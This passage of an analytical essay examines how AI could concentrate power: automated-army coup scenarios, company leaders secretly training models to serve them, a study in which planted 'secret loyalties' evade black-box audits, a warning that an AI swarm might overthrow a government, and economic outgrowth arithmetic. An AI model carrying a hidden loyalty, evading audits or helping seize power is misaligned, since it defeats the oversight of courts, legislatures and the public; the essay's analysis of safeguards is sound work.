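3. The president dismisses inspectors, prosecutors and officers who get in the way. In the past, dismissing so many people would have brought the government to a halt, but now AI does their work. Courts can still order the president to reinstate them, journalists can report what is happening, and voters can choose someone else at the next election.
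4. The president loses that election and refuses to leave. Machines clear the parliament building. The remaining human units can still step in, technicians can refuse to maintain the machines, and the supplier can withdraw its model unless the government has its own copy.
5. The president now rules by force. Foreign governments can impose sanctions, and workers can strike, but only in the jobs that AI has not taken over.

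Refusing is safest in the early steps, but at that point there is no coup to refuse. A general who objects to the drones in step 2 is only objecting to a purchase, and may look old-fashioned. By step 4 everyone can see what is happening, but fewer people can stop it. The president may not have planned any of this, and may have automated the army for good reasons before losing the election.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security forces normally restrain a government, both of which automation weakens. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow the government or let someone else do so.

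### Company leaders get ahead of the state

The other path starts inside an AI company whose research has begun to speed itself up.

| What happens | Who could still refuse or intervene |
|---|---|
| The company pulls far ahead and keeps its best model for itself | Employees, the board, and any regulator that can inspect unreleased models |
| Its leaders secretly train the model to serve them | Engineers, security staff and outside auditors |
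| The government and the army come to depend on the company's AI | Officials who insist on a second supplier, and the legislature |
| The leaders turn the state's own systems against it, or build weapons themselves | Soldiers, police, data-centre staff, power companies and foreign governments |

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a state could come to depend on the company. AI may be the only defence fast enough to stop AI-directed hacking, fraud or drones. A lead of a few months over rival companies could also grow into an enormous gap in ability, as OpenBrain's does in *AI 2027*. Taking Anthropic's model as an example, Cotra says we might then have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". A company that kept its AI to itself might be able to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

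A company's leaders would also need few accomplices. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), AI companies could acquire intelligence and cyberwar capabilities like those of a state, without a state's democratic checks. They might also gain power without intending to, if the government came to rely on them for its most important operations.

Companies have had armies before. Mukunda, in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bloomberg column republished in Bulgarian, points out that the British East India Company had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money. Britain took over the company's lands and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857, when the company had ruled much of India for about a century. The state could have intervened throughout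 that time, while many of the people with the power to make it do so profited from the company.

The American government can act more quickly, as it did when it made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026. But such an order works only if the company obeys it, and it might not stop the company from using a model internally.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, considers heads of government more dangerous than company leaders. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes led by company leaders account for only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company's power growing and has the means to stop it.

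These numbers are gut estimates, some of them combined in a simple model, so they are better for comparing routes than for judging the overall danger. The 23% also includes more than coups. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which isn't a coup because the autocrat already runs the state. In the other, a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. This removes the main obstacle each would face alone, because the company won't refuse to supply the leader and the leader won't intervene against the company.

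### Slow armies, rival companies and public consent

Armies usually adopt new equipment slowly. The Pentagon chose the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. At that pace, most soldiers would still be human many years after AI could replace them, which would leave time to pass laws. But armies buy drones much faster when they have to, as they have during the war in Ukraine. A coup also doesn't need the whole army. Park seized power with 3,500 troops. A few automated units near the capital might be enough if the rest of the army hesitated.

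Some routes to seizing power don't depend on military procurement. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes a military coup from autocratisation and from a private group building its own armed force. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warned that a swarm of AIs acting on its own might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. If so, a person who controlled such a swarm could perhaps do the same. But 2027 is very early, and slow procurement remains a serious obstacle unless hacking and persuasion alone can bring down a government.

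Competition between companies is another obstacle. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* quotes the economist Jason Furman, who called the leading edge of AI "fiercely competitive", but adds that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be pulling away from Meta and xAI. Rivals can expose a company's plot or sell the government a defence against it. They offer much less protection against a president, who can buy obedient AI from any of them, and a national project that merged the companies would end the competition between them.

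Rulers also need the public to go along with them, as Kapp discovered. Strikes lose their force as AI takes over more jobs, and surveillance makes protests easier to prevent. But an army could be automated long before the economy is, and in the meantime a general strike would still hurt. Opposition parties, courts and journalists will have AI too, though perhaps not the best systems. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentrated power doesn't by itself prove that people will lose control permanently, and anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail.

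Hadshar has described how a small group could take control without cancelling elections. She told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that checks and balances evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds". In one of her scenarios, voters grow rich and keep voting, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. This is closer to a gradual loss of influence than to a coup, and it would be harder to resist because there is no obvious moment to go on strike.

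Replacing soldiers with AI is also dangerous for the plotters, because they would have nobody left to restrain the AI if it turned out to be misaligned. This might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one could go ahead anyway, and the AI could then take power itself.

### Rules and audits

"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that companies and governments set rules on what people may order AI to do. Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing the models.

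During a coup, people disagree about what the law allows. Yoon was South Korea's lawful commander-in-chief when he declared martial law, which the constitution allows in some circumstances. The Constitutional Court took four months to remove him, but an AI army would have had to decide that night whether to obey him. A narrow rule, such as never using force to stop a parliament from voting, would have been easier to apply. But plotters can plan around narrow rules, and an AI that refuses too readily might fail to defend a legitimate government.

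Rules are little use if a model secretly serves someone else. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave models of three sizes a secret loyalty and tested whether auditors could find it by studying only the models' responses. The auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, but still detected little. Screening the training data reliably found the examples that had planted the loyalty.

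This is encouraging only if auditors can see the data. A chief executive who planted a loyalty in a model might also control the records, so auditors would need access that the company's leaders can't withdraw. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for legislation, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). They include evaluators embedded in companies and risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Internal use matters because plotters could rely on a model the public has never seen. Hot Air, which is hostile to Amodei, complains that the likely evaluators have close ties to Anthropic. Whether or not that is true, an auditor who depends on the company is a weak check on its leaders.

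The White House Accord of September 2026 does little about this problem. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*).

### Shared access and divided control

Cotra also proposes that companies sell outsiders any model they use internally, so that nobody has exclusive access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that restricting access for safety lets a handful of companies decide who can work on frontier AI. Yet a model that helps the public check a company may also help a terrorist build a weapon. "AI-Enabled Coups" suggests sharing the best systems with several stakeholders. If a model were too dangerous to release publicly, legislators, courts and independent auditors could still have access to it.

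The paper also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. How much this helps depends on how the government uses them. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each has a 5% chance of having sold a model with a secret loyalty. If each model controls a third of the army's drones by itself, the chance that at least one third is compromised is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14,

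or 14%, which is worse than with one supplier, although each plotter would control fewer drones. If all three models have to approve any use of force inside the country, the chance that all are compromised is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. The suppliers have to be truly independent, though, and one corrupted model that helped to build the other two could undo the protection.

People can divide control in a similar way. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, members of the Oversight Committee read one another's conversations with the AI, but they all belong to the same small elite. A legislature or court with its own access could watch the committee as well.

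In a September interview with CBS, quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei said that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He favoured some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he said would take years to build.

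## One country's economy outgrows the rest of the world

A country could also come to dominate the others if its economy grew faster than theirs for long enough, without a coup, a war or a secret breakthrough. Ordinary differences in growth already shift power between countries. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The Council, which advises the US president, asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence" like the one in the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries grew much faster than the rest.

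In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow all other countries combined, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop them from copying its technology.

### From desk work to robot factories

Today a company that builds a second factory has to find workers for it, and no country can produce workers the way it produces machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this limit in stages.

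AI takes over intellectual work before physical work. Once a company has trained a model, it can immediately run millions of copies, but building millions of robots would take years. Office work also produces documents and recordings that a model can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

AI then directs human workers, who wear phones with cameras and microphones. It advises each worker and coordinates whole building sites. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They estimate a factor of two from bringing average workers closer to the best, three from running every firm like the best firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. The last factor assumes that many office workers would agree to do manual work. The gain also comes only once, because there is a limit to how well people can work.

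In the next stage, robots take over manual labor from people. Once they can do all the work in mines, mills and factories, they can build more robots and more of the factories that supply the parts. This only requires the machines to be able to copy themselves collectively, not individually. Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. They add a much more speculative stage in which atomic-scale machines do the building.

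### How long a doubling takes

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot works three times as many hours and twice as well, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But building new robot factories takes longer. Allowing for this and for free AI labour, they estimate that the number of robots would at first double in roughly a year.

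Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar answer from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other, such as the aluminium that goes into aircraft. Binder took the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, replaced the workers with robots and computers, and calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries together could reproduce themselves. Output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time.

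Binder assumes no new technology apart from the AI and robots themselves. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he estimates that the doubling time would fall to between four and eight months if producers adapted their methods to robots. But the yearly doubling applies to an economy that makes mostly machines and reinvests nearly everything. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take about 20 months. Today's economy is also badly suited to such rapid growth, because it makes many consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder expects that if AGI arrived now, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

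Doublings could get shorter because manufacturers usually cut their costs as they gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before robots became twice as easy to make, which would double their growth rate. Suppose it takes three doublings and the first ones last 12 months each. Nine doublings then take

3 × 12 + 3 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 63 months,

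and leave 512 times as many robots. If every doubling took 12 months, there would be only 38 times as many after 63 months.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the shortest possible doubling time. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so they suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that machines might be faster than flies, since evolution had no reason to find the fastest design. But the animals show little more than that fast reproduction is physically possible, because an industrial system, unlike a fly, would have to build chip factories, and nobody has yet built one that reproduces itself without people.

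Energy limits how many doublings there can be. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as little power as a human body. That is about a billion times as many as companies had built by 2025, or 30 doublings. To power them, solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight would have to cover a quarter of the planet, an area nearly as large as all its land. Growth on Earth would have to slow well before the 30th doubling.

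### The growth arithmetic

Small differences in growth become very large when both countries grow fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year and a Chinese one growing 100%. Each year the American economy becomes 2.5 times as large and the Chinese one twice as large, so the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.25. After ten years it has risen by

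1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3.

If the two began at the same size, the American economy is now about nine times larger. China's economy has also grown, to 1,024 times its original size, and at its own pace it would reach America's present size in a little over three years. By then, the American economy would have grown another fifteenfold or more.

A country can also start as a minority of the world economy. Suppose it has a quarter of world output and grows 30% a year while everyone else grows 3%. Its output is a third of everyone else's at the start and has to reach nine times everyone else's for a 90% share, which is a 27-fold change. The time this takes is

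ln 27 / ln (1.30 / 1.03) ≈ 14.2 years.

The country's share of world output passes half in less than five years. The rest of the world ends up about 50% richer than it began, so most people outside the leading country might notice that they are richer before they notice that they have lost power.

Both examples assume that growth rates stay constant for a decade or more, and that the slower economies never adopt whatever makes the faster one grow so quickly. The table shows how much the second assumption matters. In every row, the leader starts with a quarter of world output and grows 30% a year.

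| Growth in the rest of the world | Years until the leader has half | Years until it has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 10% | 7 | 20 |
| 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 25% | 28 | 84 |

The last figure is impossible in practice, because 84 years of 30% growth would make the leader's economy nearly four billion times its starting size. If other countries grow almost as fast as the leader, it will reach the limits of the Earth's resources before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

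A head start is worth less than a permanently higher growth rate. Binder points out that two extra years of yearly doubling quadruple production. If a country starts with a quarter of world output and nobody else grows during those two years, its share rises to 57%. If the others then begin to double every year too, its share stays at 57%.

### When larger economies grow faster

Davidson thinks a lead could widen even if every country had the same technology. After AGI a country can turn output into more labour, by building robots and computers, and the extra labour produces more output. He represents this with the equation

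Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size of the economy, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and initially grows 6% a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40% and initially grows 4%. The country's share rises to 69% after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 98% after sixteen and a half. Shortly afterwards, its output becomes infinite in the equation, so the equation can only describe the period before physical limits take effect.

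However, countries that trade freely with each other behave like one large economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and cut itself off from trade, the countries producing the other 75% would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others in this way.

Davidson thinks the United States could use its lead in AI to produce more than the rest of the world combined, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give America about 70%. The economist Angus Maddison's estimates show a smaller rise for Britain, from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870. An eightfold rise requires starting around 1500, long before steam engines. A threefold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States exactly half of world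 output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so Davidson finds a bloc more plausible than a single country.

A bloc could split, though. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25, and people who foresee this may not want to form the bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

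Others could still catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. Davidson suggests the leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space while it is ahead. Far more energy is available there, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. Countries might divide those resources in proportion to their economies, which would preserve the leader's share without increasing it.

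### Trade and imitation

No country can make everything an AI economy needs. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and America would need a long time to replace them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. America's share of world output stays the same, and if its output doubles every year, it recovers quickly. But a country that leads in AI models and imports its machinery could lose more than one that makes its own machinery but trails in AI models.

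Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about this in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He expects a company with superintelligence to get round ASML by buying it, stealing its data, bribing its employees or hiring its suppliers. Davidson replied that ASML keeps important knowledge offline and in people's heads, and that going to its suppliers would take many months. If the company's lead is only six months, ASML can wait and do business with the next company to reach superintelligence. This reply fails if the leader sabotages its rivals in the meantime, which Kokotajlo thinks it would do.

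Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his own argument is imitation. The leader has to discover each new technology, while others can copy it. This is partly why China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and they can take apart any robot they can buy to learn how to copy it.

The size of the remaining gap depends on how fast followers copy the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI competition in which a follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of its gap with the leader each month. At 5%, the gap halves in about 13 months if the leader stops. If the leader's research instead outpaces the follower's by a constant amount each month, the gap settles at 20 times that amount. Imitation then limits the lead but doesn't end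 it, and the limit rises if the leader keeps accelerating.

Companies would also spread the technology abroad because doing so is profitable. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company would earn a lot by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Germany would then have both the robots and the factories to make more. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer. Davidson thinks it might forbid sales to authoritarian countries, as it already does with chips, or might act if a small group had seized power and wanted to dominate the world.

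American policy in 2026 could both limit and encourage the spread of AI technology. The government restricts China's access to chips and has brought countries such as Japan and Qatar into Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains. Together, these steps look like the beginnings of a bloc. But the Council of Economic Advisers also describes technology exports as a way to establish American dominance, even though other countries learn from those exports.

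A single company is even less likely to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and keeps its monopoly on the best AI for another nine months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else. Davidson still thinks this is unlikely, but he now finds it more plausible than he first did because the company might have superintelligence to design the machines.

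### Minerals, fuel and regulation

Binder doesn't think raw materials would stop an industrial explosion. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so even large increases in its costs barely affect the total. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. That would lower an annual growth rate of 0.79 by about 0.02.

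Oil is scarcer, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining supply. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At today's costs, switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

Chips may be a more serious bottleneck. Commenters on Binder's work doubted that anyone could double advanced chip production every year, because the machines are so complex and take so long to deliver. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to overbuild chip factories. But he had not studied chipmaking in detail, and his tables could hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

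Regulation could slow construction more than a shortage of any mineral. Binder argues that some state would always allow the robots, because it would become much richer than its neighbours within a few years. That argument holds only if the permissive state can get the chips and the AI. Export controls could deny it both, so restricting the robots becomes easier when fewer countries control the supply.

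### Why many economists expect modest growth

Most economists do not expect growth like this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year. Even if, by 2030, AI outperformed people at most intellectual and physical tasks and robots could help in any home or factory, the economists expected growth of only 3.5%. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the modest effects of earlier technologies.

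Some low estimates come from studying AI much weaker than AGI. Daron Acemoglu forecasts that AI will raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6% in total over ten years, based on the tasks that present systems might realistically take over. The Council of Economic Advisers observes that the usual estimates, which run up to 45%, all assume AI can replace only part of human labour. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, where machines can do everything, the economy grows at least 45% every year.

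Other economists take advanced AI seriously but expect slow growth because of "weak links", tasks that hold up everything else. A drug company with a brilliant AI chemist still has to wait for its clinical trials. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit such a model to American history. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), one of their results is that output would be about 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), which itself argues for at least 30%.

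Binder answers that workers can move to the tasks that machines can't do. If people still have to do one task in twenty, they can all do that one, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short again. Jones could accept this calculation, since the disagreement is about how soon machines could do the other nineteen. A 20-fold rise over ten years means growth of 35% a year, but over fifty years it means only 6%. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining work, which may require skills they lack, as surgery would for a lorry driver.

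Binder's calculation shows that physical production could grow very fast after full automation, but not that full automation is near. The economists' models mostly don't show that it is far off, because they project it from past automation by less capable machines. Models that predict explosive growth also produce some odd results. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in its model was $25 trillion, about a fifth of world output.

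### Would rivals let it happen?

Nuclear weapons weaken the link between wealth and domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either. Davidson conceded that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead would eventually have the technology to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces. Until then, even a small nuclear power could refuse the leading country's demands.

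Rivals would also have more warning than in *AI 2027*. Satellites can photograph power stations and robot factories, and even at 30% growth the leader needs almost five years to reach half of world output. Other countries could use the time to form their own bloc, withhold minerals and machinery, or attack. But building factories breaks no international rule, and each year's growth looks like success rather than aggression, so rivals might struggle to agree on when to act. Under Plan A, governments would confine AI-driven growth to jointly monitored zones before one country's lead became a problem.

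### Investment, power and robots so far

The first step has begun, at least in spending. AI investment added 1.3% to American GDP, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025. This counts company spending on things like data centres, not any productivity gains from using them. For comparison, American railway investment peaked at 2.6% of GDP in 1854. Private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 came to more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union.

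Electricity use has grown less. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use roughly twice as much electricity by 2030. Total world electricity use grew about 4% in 2024. It would have to grow 19% a year to double in four years, as Binder forecasts American generation will.

Robots are still far from making more robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, and the number in use grew 9% to about 4.7 million. At that rate, the number in use would double in eight years, compared with one year in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. Humanoid robots are getting cheaper, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500. Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are much simpler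 tasks than running a mine.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. China would start that race well ahead, having installed more than half of the industrial robots added worldwide in 2024, compared with about 6% for the United States.

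## AI spreads slowly and the balance of power shifts over decades

The balance of power could also shift substantially without an explosion in research or industry. In this scenario AI keeps improving, but firms, ministries and armies take decades to learn to use it well, and the countries that learn fastest gain power relative to the rest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be this slow. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to change a great deal.

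Small differences in growth add up over such a long time. If one country grows 3% a year and another 2%, then after 30 years the first has gained

(1.03 / 1.02)³⁰ ≈ 1.34,

or about a third, on the second. No single year would look like a turning point.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require new jobs, habits and laws. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides, which have the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

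| Stage | Example | Main limits on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Chips, money and new ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Testing in places where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Time to learn and to change habits |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each user | Agreement among many people and organisations |

AI can be slow to put into use even when invention moves quickly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because each round put people at risk. Workers also know a lot about their companies that nobody has written down, so an AI may have to learn each workplace separately.

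The last two stages can be slow for good reasons, and hospitals are an example. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis.

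Habits matter even when a product is free. Nearly a year after ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users chose them on a given day, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated by the technology publisher O'Reilly. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, reports that use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. So better design can quickly remove some barriers that look like human habit, but it does much less about the kind of barrier that has kept air traffic control on mid-twentieth-century technology.

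### Electrification, from 1882 to the 1920s

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Factories at the time usually had one large steam engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. In 1899 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

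The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. But owners had to pay for new buildings, train workers differently and give them more freedom on the factory floor, so anyone with a usable old factory had a reason to wait. By about 1920 motors supplied more than half of factory power, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly over the following decade. The economic historian Paul David, whose work the Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on, found that electricity didn't show up in the productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened.

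Inventing electrical technology early did not guarantee success with it. Michael Faraday discovered the principle behind the electric generator in London in 1831, and London had a public power station months before New York did. Yet before the First World War, London had more than sixty electricity suppliers using many different voltages and frequencies, and Britain did not start building a national grid until the late 1920s.

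AI should spread faster than electricity in at least one respect, because a new model can reach a billion phones without anyone laying new cables. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from reorganising work around it. But AI may also help with the reorganising. Unlike an electric motor, a good enough model could advise a factory owner on where to put the machines.

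### Why the first inventor often loses

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies faster than their rivals. He thinks other scholars pay too much attention to who invents things and who dominates a few glamorous industries. According to Chang Che's review of the book in the New Yorker, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the industries that supposedly made America the leading economy.

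Ding argues that to spread a technology widely, a country needs schools, training and common technical standards that produce large numbers of competent, ordinary engineers. Germany had the best chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States was better at spreading mechanical engineering. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, while American firms put computers to use across more of the economy. If AI follows this pattern, a country may gain more from a million accountants, nurses and mechanics who use it well than from a hundred star researchers.

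Electrification fits this theory only partly. The American economy overtook Britain's before electric motors had changed many factories, and Ding gives more of the credit to machine tools and interchangeable parts. Electricity is better evidence for how long a technology's benefits take to arrive than for which country wins. The theory also rests on only a handful of industrial revolutions, and the countries differed in population, resources and losses in war.

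In 2023 Ding argued that China was much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. That may be out of date in manufacturing, given China's lead in industrial robots.

### How power shifts

Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer a dated story to set against *AI 2027*. When its authors asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. But their four stages and Ding's theory together suggest a scenario like this:

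1. **Capable models become cheap.** Companies learn one another's methods, and open-weight models push prices down towards the cost of running them. Users get most of the benefit, and a few months' lead in building models is worth little.
2. **Firms reorganise unevenly.** Software companies move first, and hospitals and airlines much later. New firms often gain before old ones because they have nothing to replace.
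3. **Ministries follow, with mistakes.** New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law. But if a tax office waits too long, people will take their questions to a private chatbot that nobody holds to account. Good laws speed things up, as an American law of 2000 did for online commerce by making electronic signatures valid.
4. **Armies adopt AI under safety rules.** They start with maintenance, supplies and intelligence reports, and trust it with weapons only after years of testing.
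5. **The gains accumulate.** After twenty or thirty years, the countries with the most skilled users have larger economies and more effective governments and armed forces.

The essay leaves out military AI, so support for the fourth step has to come from elsewhere, such as naval history. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, yet by 1942 the American and Japanese navies were far better at fighting with carriers. But a major war could shorten this step to a few years, as the rapid spread of drones in Ukraine suggests.

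Open institutions should help a country adopt AI well. Journalists and courts expose tools that don't work, and firms can try things without asking permission. An authoritarian government can order every state hospital to use AI by next year, but hospital managers then have a reason to report success even if the tools fail. Orders like this may still work well for simple, measurable tasks, such as installing robots.

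Narayanan and Kapoor think countries have little reason to race into careless adoption, because a country that puts unsafe AI in its hospitals mostly harms its own patients. They compare this to nuclear power, which caused no arms race and faced a public backlash over safety in many countries. The comparison doesn't cover AI used for hacking or weapons, where the harm falls on someone else.

### Open models and the middle powers

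This is a hopeful scenario for countries without a frontier AI company. They can buy or download models that others paid to develop, and compete on how well they use them. A middle power with good schools and a competent civil service might even adopt AI faster than the United States or China.

The danger is that countries come to depend on a foreign AI supplier. When the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, customers everywhere lost them for 18 days. The models were so new that few organisations can have relied on them. Ten years into this scenario, a similar order could stop work in another country's hospitals and tax offices.

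Users can keep running an open-weight model they have downloaded, even if the developer's government tries to cut off access. Open models trail the best closed ones, but that matters less if users need years to learn to make good use of either. Companies that sell closed models can compete by helping customers put the models to use. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on advice about pesticides.

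Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open releases, partly because a world that relies on one model shares all its weaknesses, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They admit that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also oppose export controls and other limits on who can have powerful AI, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and falling costs make the limits harder to enforce. This argument is stronger for models than for the most advanced chips.

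China has made openness part of its diplomacy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and in 2026 China offered to cooperate with developing countries on open-source AI. China gives up little by making this offer, because its companies have already published many of their best models. If engineers in Nairobi or Jakarta learn to work with Chinese models, Chinese firms will find it easier to sell them cloud services, phones and eventually chips. By Ding's reasoning, the engineers' training could matter more than the models themselves.

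The recipients would still need computing power, and China has few advanced chips to spare. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia. A ministry in Jakarta could therefore end up running a Chinese model on American chips and depending on both governments. It could reduce the risk by using several suppliers and keeping an open-weight model in reserve, although it would have trouble checking any of the models for a secret loyalty.

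### Adoption and productivity figures

People can adopt AI quickly but use it for little of their work. In August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875%. This estimate assumes that people get about a quarter more done in each hour they use AI.

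The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American firms whether they use AI. About 18% said they did in November 2025, and 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031, though adoption often speeds up midway. Factory electrification took about twenty years to go from 5% to 50%, but those percentages measure the share of work done by electric motors, whereas a firm counts as an AI user in the survey even if only one department uses it.

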